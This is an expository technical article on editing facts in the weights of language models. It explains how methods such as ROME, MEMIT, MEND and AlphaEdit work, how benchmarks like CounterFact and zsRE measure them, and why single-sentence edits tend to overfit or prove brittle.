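# Overfitting and brittleness in weight edits to AI models

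## Weight edits, the methods that make them, and the usual tests

A weight edit is a targeted change to the parameters of a trained AI model, meant to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. Researchers also call the practice model editing or knowledge editing. A typical edit uses one sentence or a handful as training material, and it commonly fails in two ways. The edited model may give the new answer to questions that have a different correct answer, which researchers call overfitting. Or it may return to the old answer when someone rewords the question or asks it in another setting, in which case the edit is brittle. Most of the evidence comes from editing facts in openly available language models with up to about 9 billion parameters.

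### What an edit changes, and why anyone makes one

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It mostly does this by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of other numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, and after that they normally stay fixed. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes the model's knowledge as implicit in these tables, the weight matrices. No row reads "Microsoft, founder, Bill Gates". The knowledge becomes outdated when the world changes.

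*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rate Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the answer to a question about the British prime minister. Training a new model would fix this, but it is very expensive. Developers also cannot find every such error before release, so they need a way to correct errors afterwards, like a software patch.

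The obvious alternative to editing weights is to put the correct information in the prompt. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues that this should replace editing altogether. But something has to find the right text for each question, and that text can disturb answers to unrelated questions. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a prompting method called IKE on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. IKE places the new fact and some demonstrations before the question. On one standard dataset, it produced the new answer 99.61% of the time, but only 35.57% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. GPT-J is weak by present standards, and current models probably handle irrelevant context much better, so the second figure should not count for much today. Still, an edited model needs no lookup or extra text, and anyone who copies the weights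 also gets the change.

Some editing research has a scientific aim. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built ROME, the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find out where a model stores its facts, and said they did not intend it for large-scale practical use. Editing for any purpose requires access to the weights, which outsiders have only for open models.

### What an edit request contains

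Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the subject is Microsoft, the relation is "founded by" and the object is Bill Gates. (The example leaves out Microsoft's other founder, Paul Allen.) The edit replaces Bill Gates with Steve Jobs. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes such a request as (s, r, o → o*), where o* is the edit target, here Steve Jobs. The editing method works on text, so the request also needs an edit prompt, which can be a question, such as "Who is the founder of Microsoft?", or the opening of a sentence, such as "Microsoft was founded by".

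Researchers test edits with false statements because the model may already have partly learned a true one. Meng and colleagues pointed to earlier findings that standard tests often used answers the model had rated as likely before the edit, which made editing look easier than it is. The claim that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft starts with a low probability, so if the model gives that answer after the edit, the edit is the likely cause.

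The request does not specify how far the change should reach, so Yao and colleagues define an editing scope. If f is the original model, f* the edited one and y* the edit target, an ideal edit gives f*(x) = y* for every input x inside the scope and f*(x) = f(x) for every input outside it. "Who established Microsoft?" is inside the scope, and "Who is the founder of Amazon?" is outside it. "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" fits neither case. Its answer should change, since Steve Jobs and Bill Gates went to different colleges, but not to the edit target, "Steve Jobs". Yao and colleagues added a separate measure, portability, for such questions.

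### Three families of methods

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit. An optimiser calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of "Steve Jobs" after the edit prompt, shifts the weights in the direction that raises it, and repeats this until the probability is high. To limit damage elsewhere in the model, researchers often change only one layer or cap how far each weight can move.

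A learned editor is a second network that turns an edit request into a weight update. The best-known one, MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, is trained to transform the update that fine-tuning would have made into one that carries the edit over to related inputs, such as rephrasings of the edit prompt, and leaves unrelated ones alone. In each round of training, MEND edits the model, and the training procedure adjusts MEND based on the edited model's results on a related input and an unrelated one. Training takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters, and each edit then takes a fraction of a second.

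Locate-then-edit methods begin with an experiment to find where a model recalls facts. Meng and colleagues found that certain middle layers are decisive when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. ROME computes a small update to one such layer so that, for example, the model names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. An edit took about two seconds on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads the update over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

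Zhang and colleagues observe that these different procedures share one main objective, maximising the probability of the edit target after the edit prompt. A very crude change to the model can satisfy that objective.

### Methods that keep edits outside the weights

Other methods store the new facts beside the model. SERAC keeps a list of edits and a classifier that estimates whether an incoming question falls within the scope of one of them. If it does, a separate model answers using the stored edit; otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE attaches a codebook of stored corrections to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Whether these methods count as editing depends partly on the definition used. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, include methods that add new trainable parts, such as GRACE. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) excludes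 methods that query an external knowledge base, on the ground that they augment a model without editing its parameters.

Memory-based methods are also brittle, but the cause is a missed lookup rather than a badly shaped change to the weights. A stored edit helps only if the lookup matches the question to it. *ManiEdit* (2026) identifies reworded questions as a weak point, along with storage and computation that grow with every edit. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat, under the scoring usual in editing research, GRACE gave the new answer to 98.6% of edit prompts but only 31.9% of their paraphrases. In experiments by Yao and colleagues on GPT-J, SERAC scored 90.16% on edit prompts and 89.96% on paraphrases, but only 17.79% when the question used an alias or synonym for the subject.

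### Efficacy, paraphrase generalisation and locality

Almost every study of weight edits reports three measurements.

Efficacy is how often the edited model answers the edit prompt itself with the edit target. If the edit prompt was "Who is the founder of Microsoft?", the tester asks exactly that and checks whether the model answers "Steve Jobs".

Paraphrase generalisation is how often the edit target still comes out when the tester rewords the prompt, for instance as "Who established Microsoft?"

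Locality is the extent to which an edit preserves the answers it should not affect. For example, the model should answer "Who is the founder of Amazon?" as it did before the edit.

The names vary between papers. Efficacy is also called "reliability", and locality "specificity". Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, use "locality" to mean that the edit changes few parameters. "Generalisation" on its own is the least consistent term. Yao and colleagues measured it with rephrased prompts, but Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, use it to mean that the model can apply the new fact in unseen complex tasks.

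Papers also differ in how they count a successful edit. Yao and colleagues count a success when the edit target is the model's top answer. Meng and colleagues, on their own dataset, count one when the edit target becomes more probable than the original answer. Under the second rule, an edit from "Bill Gates" to "Steve Jobs" passes if "Steve Jobs" becomes the more probable of the two, even if the model would output a third name. Yang and colleagues found other scoring practices that inflate the scores of editing methods much more.

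### CounterFact and zsRE

Two datasets supply most of the published numbers. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, each requesting a false fact. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains:

- the edit prompt, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", with the true answer and the edit target
- two paraphrase prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in"
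- ten neighbourhood prompts about other institutions in Ankara, such as "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in", where the answer should remain Ankara
- open-ended prompts, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", which draw on the fact without asking for it.

For the neighbourhood prompts, Meng and colleagues chose subjects that share the edited subject's original answer, because a model represents such subjects in similar ways and an edit to one is therefore more likely to affect the others.

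The second dataset, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* by Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017). They built it to train systems to pull facts out of text by answering questions about it. They paid crowd workers to write question templates for whole relations ("Where did x graduate from?", "What is x's alma mater?") and filled in the names automatically. For roughly $1,250, this gave them 1,192 usable templates covering 120 relations, and from these more than 30 million examples. Editing researchers later adopted the data, which suits tests of paraphrase generalisation because it has several phrasings for each relation. The facts in zsRE are true, and a typical record in the editing version has the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rephrased question, and one unrelated question, about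 the end of the Wave Hill walk-off.

That unrelated question is chosen at random, so it is a weak test of locality. The results of Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL show how weak it is. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy, CounterFact | Paraphrase, CounterFact | Locality, CounterFact | Locality, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 |
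| Fine-tuning with capped changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 23.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 24.2 |

On zsRE, no method appears to do any harm. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning and MEND spoil about half of the neighbouring answers that the unedited model got right. ROME's score of 75.4 is a small loss from the unedited model's 78.1, which is below 100 because the model does not know all the facts. The methods differ little in efficacy.

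CounterFact also has a gap, because its neighbourhood prompts change the subject but keep the relation. They therefore don't test other facts about the edited subject, such as when Microsoft was founded. A model that answered "Steve Jobs" to every question about Microsoft after an edit could still get full marks on efficacy, paraphrase generalisation and locality.

Both datasets remain in use. *Moir* (2026) calls CounterFact a standard benchmark, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tests partly on zsRE. Yang and colleagues have since assembled a third dataset, QAEdit, with 19,249 questions from three general question-answering collections. They edit the model only on questions it first got wrong, which is closer to how an editor would work in practice.

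### Overfitting and brittleness

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training data but poorly on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind that the developers kept out of training. Developers can stop training when the score on the held-out examples begins to fall. An edit may have only one training example, which leaves nothing to hold back. It is also unclear what "the same kind" would mean, since one sentence about Microsoft could represent questions about Microsoft, about founders, or about both. Mitchell and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit even with a limit on how far the weights can move, and that both locality and generalisation suffer.

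The word "overfitting" has caused some confusion because papers define it differently. Meng and colleagues used it for an edit that works on its exact sentence but fails on paraphrases, and used "underfitting" for one that spreads the new answer to unrelated subjects. Zhang and colleagues use "editing overfit" for an increased tendency to answer with the edit target when a question shares the edit's subject or relation but has a different correct answer. If the edit target is Steve Jobs and the edited model names him as the founder of Amazon, that is underfitting in the first usage and overfitting in the second. Later work, including that of Ye and colleagues, follows the second usage, which is also more natural because the model has learned a pattern that fits its one example perfectly but is wrong in general.

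Brittleness is failure under small changes of wording, context or task. Meng and colleagues give an example of failure under a change of wording. They edited GPT-2 XL, by fine-tuning with capped changes, to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. When the prompt began "Pierre Curie often collaborated with", the model continued with scientists developing vaccines, but when it began "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", the model continued with the discovery of radium. A change of context might be an extra sentence before the question. ROME partially guards against this by computing each edit with short random texts before the prompt. Without them, its combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The question about the founder's college is an example of a change of task.

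There can be a trade-off between overfitting and brittleness. The model that outputs "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up is badly overfitted but will pass every paraphrase test. Capping the changes protected most neighbouring answers in the table above but left an edit that failed on half of the paraphrases. Both faults can also occur in the same edit, as with MEND, which failed on many paraphrases and changed many neighbouring answers.

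The wording of an edit request can matter. Benz and colleagues used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that China is on the continent of Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. An edit that made Paris the capital of Germany, with the subject in the middle of the sentence, and one that began with the two words "Sri Lanka" did no such damage. These three cases were hand-picked, but they agree with earlier reports that a single-token subject at the very start of the prompt can wreck a model under ROME. ROME's implementation was partly at fault because it treated internal representations of the subject inconsistently, so Yang and colleagues used a corrected version in their tests.

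## Why a few example sentences do not determine what an edit teaches

An edit trains a model on one or a few sentences, but the editor expects correct behaviour on many others. Ye and colleagues argue that the training sentences cannot ensure this by themselves, because they determine only what the model outputs on the text they contain. Many different models fit that text equally well but behave differently on other text. Inductive bias determines which of these models the edit produces. The term means whatever leads a learning method to one solution rather than another that fits its data equally well.

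### Many models fit the same edit

The argument applies to edits a more general one about language models by Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. A model with parameters θ amounts to a collection of probabilities P_θ(next token | opening), one set for every possible opening of a text. Multiplying them along a text x gives P_θ(x), the probability of the whole text. If p(x) is the probability of x in the training data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch between data and model:

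KL(p ‖ P_θ) = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / P_θ(x)], summed over all texts x

A text that never occurs in the data has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum.

Functional non-identifiability means that the data do not determine the model's behaviour. Two models can both reach KL = 0 and still have P_θ1(· | z) ≠ P_θ2(· | z) after an opening z for which p(z) = 0. Parameter non-identifiability means that the behaviour does not determine the weights, so P_θ1 and P_θ2 can agree on every text even though θ1 ≠ θ2. This matters for edits because an edit is further training, and models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers (the standard language-model architecture) with the same pretraining loss ended up 10% apart in accuracy after fine-tuning.

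In an edit, the data consist of only the edit sentence. The question "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" is absent from it, so p(z) = 0 and a perfect fit does not determine the answer. This account is idealised, since a model that perfectly fit a one-sentence distribution would write only that sentence. Real methods minimise −log P_θ(Steve Jobs | edit prompt), often with a penalty for changing outputs on other text. The conclusion still holds because this loss has no term for the university question either. The penalty can rule out models that garble ordinary text, but it does not specify which answers ought to change.

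Reizinger and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment. They trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules, that the numbers of a's and b's match and that no a follows a b. The researchers then gave the model eight-letter openings that broke the order rule, and so could not occur in training, and checked whether its completions would still make the numbers match. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers also trained two other models with an extra signal, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but kept the numbers equal at widely different rates, so the loss cannot explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias.

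### Four rules that fit one edit

Suppose the edit prompt is "Who is the founder of Microsoft?" and the edit target is Steve Jobs. At least four rules would produce that answer, but they would produce different answers to related questions.

| Rule that the edited model follows | "Who established Microsoft?" | "When was Microsoft founded?" | "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" |
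|---|---|---|---|---|
| This exact question gives Steve Jobs | Bill Gates | 1975 | Jeff Bezos | Harvard |
| Asking for Microsoft's founder gives Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | 1975 | Jeff Bezos | Steve Jobs, Reed College or Harvard |
| Any mention of Microsoft gives Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | Jeff Bezos | Steve Jobs |
| Asking for any company's founder gives Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs | 1975 | Steve Jobs | Steve Jobs, Reed College or Harvard |
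| *Answer the editor wants* | Steve Jobs | 1975 | Jeff Bezos | Reed College |

All four rules score 100% on efficacy. Only the paraphrase exposes the exact-question rule, only the founding-year question exposes the any-mention rule, and only the Amazon question exposes the any-founder rule. An evaluation that leaves out one of these questions will pass a model that has learned the corresponding rule. CounterFact, for instance, has no equivalent of the founding-year question.

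Even the intended rule does not determine the answer to the university question, because that question mentions the founder without asking who he is. A model might react to the words "founder" and "Microsoft" and answer "Steve Jobs". It might recall Jobs first, then his college, and answer "Reed". Or it might answer "Harvard" from an association it learned in pretraining, which the edit did not change. Ye and colleagues found that recent chat models often get such questions right by working through the steps in their reply.

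Edited models rarely follow one rule exactly. Each rule can raise the probability of "Steve Jobs" by some amount, and the rule a model follows most closely tends to vary with the editing method. For MEMIT, it tends to be the any-mention rule. MEMIT overfitted less when Ye and colleagues lowered its learning rate, which sets the size of each step in the calculation, even though the original rate had satisfied the edit objective just as well.

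How a model generalizes from a set of facts also depends on whether it gets them in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using the same facts and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, each fact gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, and the model had to pick the right name when the description came first. With the facts in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had followed a description in other training sentences, whatever the description in the question. This is similar to the any-founder rule in the table.

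But Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed statements when the facts belonged to a large, connected set of articles about invented categories, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from other facts in the set. A typical edit supplies an isolated fact, without related facts to support it.

### Which other answers should change

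A better inductive bias would select the right rule only if someone could say which rule is right. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) doubt that, in many cases, anyone can. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, they treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should take in new information. They list twelve open problems, several of which concern which other beliefs should change along with the edited one.

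A new fact may be compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which of these worlds is closest to ours. The Microsoft edit has the same problem. If Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, no one has established whether he also founded Apple, whether Paul Allen is still a co-founder of Microsoft, or whether Bill Gates finished his degree. The problem gets harder as the edited belief becomes more important. Hase and colleagues ask, for example, what the Apollo missions brought back if the moon is made of cheese.

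Many implications are also a matter of degree. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may reasonably disagree about how much. The right conclusion depends on prior beliefs, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An odd answer after an edit may therefore follow reasonably from the model's other beliefs. An edit request such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source, evidence or conversation that would help a reader decide how to interpret it.

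To get a case with known right answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from named entities and relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They added dependencies between properties, so that a person's place of education makes some occupations more likely than others. From this world they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on it from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the corpus, which counts how often each claim appears and uses those counts to compute the probability of every other claim. For each edit, they gave the Bayesian model enough further observations to make the new claim very probable, then used the resulting probabilities as the correct answers. They made the same edit to the language model using rank-one LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning.

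Some of the edits should have changed a second fact about the same subject. On these, accuracy on the edit prompt rose from 90% to 100%, while accuracy on the dependent fact fell from 97% to 1%. Answers about other subjects hardly changed. The correct answer to the dependent question had changed and the model seems to have kept the old one, so the fall to 1% is probably not a sign of damage. In one example, the edit gave Grace Stone Coates a different university. In this world, that made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer, but the language model did not make that inference. It also did not come to accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it.

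The experiment used one editing method on a tiny model, which had not learned the meanings of words such as "not" and "or" even before the edit. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, but their explanation for the failure does not depend on size. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and the later training that makes chatbots truthful uses a fixed set of human labels. Neither requires the model to revise related beliefs when a fact changes, so it is not obvious how a few training steps on one answer would cause such a revision. However, they mention some evidence that models sometimes learn more from training data that has proved informative about later data. Models may therefore have a rudimentary ability to revise beliefs, but current editing methods do not clearly use it.

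### How an edit differs from ordinary training

All learning from finite data is underdetermined, so a sceptic could say that non-identifiability explains nothing about edits in particular. The premise is correct. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare ordinary training to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They trained image, language and medical models several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models had equivalent scores on held-out data but behaved differently when test conditions departed from those in training.

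Models often learn well even when their training data don't determine a single solution. The no-free-lunch theorems state that no algorithm can do well on every problem without strong assumptions, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a good deal of structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure. We still need to explain why these biases work so much worse for edits.

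A few examples do not determine what an edit teaches, partly because they lack the variety that lets a large training set eliminate most crude rules. A model that named the same person as the founder of every company would get the first training sentence about Amazon's founder wrong. A one-sentence edit set contains no such sentence, and the original training data is usually absent during the edit. Unless the method adds a penalty, only the current weights keep the model answering "Jeff Bezos". An edit with one example also lacks the held-out check, which D'Amour and colleagues describe as a guarantee about average performance on future data of the same kind.

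Editing also searches for a solution differently from training. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes editing as finding the position in the model where the least effort steers the output to the target, and raises the question of what ensures that such a change works through the sentence's meaning rather than a shortcut. A bias that works well when a model learns from a large corpus gives no reason to trust the easiest change to a trained model.

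That finished model also influences how far the change spreads. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula from Ren and Sutherland for what one small training step on an example (x, y) does to the predictions for another prompt x′:

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here π is the model's output probabilities and η is the learning rate. G is the error signal from the training example, which is larger when the model gave the answer y a low probability. K measures how much the outputs on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and A converts the resulting change into log probabilities.

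If x is the edit prompt and x′ is the Amazon question, a large K means that making "Steve Jobs" a more likely answer for Microsoft tends to make it more likely for Amazon too. K depends on what the model has already learned. Pretraining presumably makes the model treat "founder of" and "established" as similar, so an edit on one phrasing carries over to the other. The same training also makes founder questions similar to each other, so the edit can change answers about other companies. The formula is an approximation for small steps and can be inaccurate for methods that make large changes.

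Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spread in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained language models from three families on 1,320 generated texts, most of them odd or false, using a fresh copy of the model for each text. For 20 to 40 batches in a row, each training batch contained the text and seven ordinary examples. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The word was far less likely to appear in answers to questions about countries or jobs.

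The best predictor of how much the keyword spread was the probability the model gave it at that point in the text before training. The keyword spread to unrelated questions when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and hardly spread otherwise. This agrees with the formula, in which a less probable answer produces a larger error signal. The standard tests use false edit targets that are improbable by design, so they may overstate how much a correction would spread if the model already assigned it a reasonable probability.

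Further examples can remove wrong rules one at a time. Adding the Amazon question with the answer "Jeff Bezos" counts against the any-founder rule, and adding Microsoft's founding year counts against the any-mention rule. Ye and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to improve generalisation, but one that takes a lot of data and computation. The added examples also need correct answers. An editor can easily look up who founded Amazon, but no reference work records whether Steve Jobs would still have founded Apple if he had founded Microsoft.

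## Locate-then-edit methods and the link from subject to new answer

Locate-then-edit methods impose a hand-chosen inductive bias by fixing in advance which weights may change. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all act at the point where the model has just processed the subject's name. This protects facts about most other subjects, but it protects other facts about the same subject much less, because a question about Microsoft's headquarters can pass through the same internal representation as a question about its founder.

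### How causal tracing locates a fact

A transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Each layer adds two things to the state. The attention module adds information drawn from this token and earlier ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds something computed from this token's state alone. For token i and layer l,

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

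where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. The model reads its prediction off the last token's state in the top layer. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the answer "Seattle" has to come out of the state at "downtown", although it depends on the words "Space Needle" earlier in the sentence.

Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing to find the states that carry this information. They run the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, they save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, which removes most of the information about the subject. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the computation continue from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information the answer depends on.

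The researchers ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. The researchers also restored MLP and attention outputs separately, in runs of ten neighbouring layers. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

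Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has learned about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. ROME always uses the last token of the subject's name, but that token is not always the decisive one. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and the model did not need the word "Electric" to place Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo.

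### ROME's key, value and update

An MLP contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's state into a longer list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which the incoming list is a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under it. To edit a fact, ROME changes W so that the subject's key retrieves a different value. In GPT-2 XL, it changes only the W in layer 18.

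The first step is to compute the key. ROME runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, reads the input to W at the name's last token, and takes the average:

k\* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject and xⱼ is one of N random openings. In their detailed settings, Meng and colleagues use 20 openings, each five or ten tokens long. The formula does not include the relation.

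Next, ROME searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the edit target. The weights stay fixed during the search. ROME overwrites the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, and gradient descent adjusts z to reduce

L(z) = average over j of −log P(o\* | xⱼ + p) + a penalty for changed predictions after "s is a"

where p is the edit prompt and o\* the edit target. The first term is small when the model answers "Steve Jobs". The second compares the model's continuations of "Microsoft is a" with those of the unedited model, so that Microsoft remains a company. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss reaches 0.05.

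The last step changes W so that k\* retrieves v\*. ROME requires Ŵk\* = v\* exactly and, within that limit, keeps the outputs for a large collection of other keys as close as possible to their stored values. If the columns of K are those keys and the columns of V their values, the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

ROME assumes that pretraining has made W the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, so WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement for the new pair gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Nobody has the full list of keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which is why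 the method is called Rank-One Model Editing.

### How much another key changes

The update also acts on keys other than k\*. Multiplying it by an arbitrary key k gives

(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the change the edit makes for the edited key. The fraction is the share of that change that applies to k.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let C be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula, and let the edited key be (1, 0). Suppose W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so this key retrieves (3, 1), and the edit should make it retrieve (1, 5). The retrieved vector must change by (−2, 4), so the new matrix has rows (1, 1) and (5, 2). All keys below have length 1, and entries are rounded.

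| Key | Cosine with edited key | Output before | Output after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 5) | 100% |
| (0.9, 0.44) | 0.9 | (3.14, 1.77) | (1.34, 5.37) | 90% |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | (2.37, 2.23) | (1.37, 4.23) | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 0% |

With identity covariance and keys of equal length, the share is the cosine of the angle between them. If Amazon's key had cosine 0.9 with Microsoft's, an edit to Microsoft would give Amazon 90% of the push towards Steve Jobs. Whether the model's answer for Amazon's founder then changes depends on how strongly it associated Amazon with Jeff Bezos and on how later layers process the push.

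Real keys are longer lists and C is far from the identity, which usually reduces how much an edit affects other keys. Many keys resemble each other because they share components that are common in all text, and C⁻¹ gives those components less weight. Suppose two keys of length 1 have entries with squares 0.95 and 0.05, and the second entry is positive in one key and negative in the other. Their cosine is 0.9, so if C were the identity, 90% of a change made for one key would reach the other. If ordinary keys vary ten times as much along the first direction as along the second (C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal), the shared part counts for a tenth as much, and the share of the change that reaches the other key falls to 0.045/0.145, or 31%. This probably explains part of ROME's good locality on CounterFact. However, a key identical to k\* receives the whole change whatever C is.

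### MEMIT's batches and layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. A second ROME edit can disturb the first, because its update leaks into the first edit's key according to the same formula and C contains no record of earlier edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT to install many facts together. It stacks the new keys into a matrix K₁ and solves for all of them at once:

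Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R is the desired values for the new keys minus the values W currently retrieves for them. C₀ is the estimated covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves existing outputs better but installs the new facts less completely.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference between ROME and MEMIT as a relaxed constraint. ROME requires the edited key to retrieve its new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. In the example above, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the edited key's output halfway to its new value and the output for the key at cosine 0.9 by 45% of the full change. The neighbour's output still changes 90% as much as the edited key's, but both change less than under ROME.

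MEMIT makes up some of the shortfall by editing several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 8 that would produce the edit target. Working upwards, it then assigns one sixth of the required change to layer 3, reruns the model to get the new hidden states, assigns one fifth of the remaining change to layer 4, and so on until it assigns the rest to layer 8. The rerun is necessary because a change in one layer alters the keys that reach the next.

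After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% paraphrase generalisation and 73.7% locality for MEMIT, compared with 83.5% locality in the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three and had already begun to degrade at 32 edits. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases than MEMIT but had slightly worse locality, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

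### AlphaEdit's protected directions

MEMIT weighs new facts against old ones in a single sum, so it can sacrifice some accuracy on the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace this compromise with a projection. They collect keys for 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, form a matrix K₀ from them, and look for directions in which these keys have almost no component. P is the matrix that keeps only those directions. An update of the form ΔP then satisfies

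(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the sampled keys retrieve what they did before. In a series of edits, with Kₚ holding the keys of earlier ones, the two methods compare as follows:

MEMIT: Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The change takes one line of code in MEMIT, and P needs computing only once per model. The guarantee is approximate in practice because real data rarely leave any direction completely empty. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as empty when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01.

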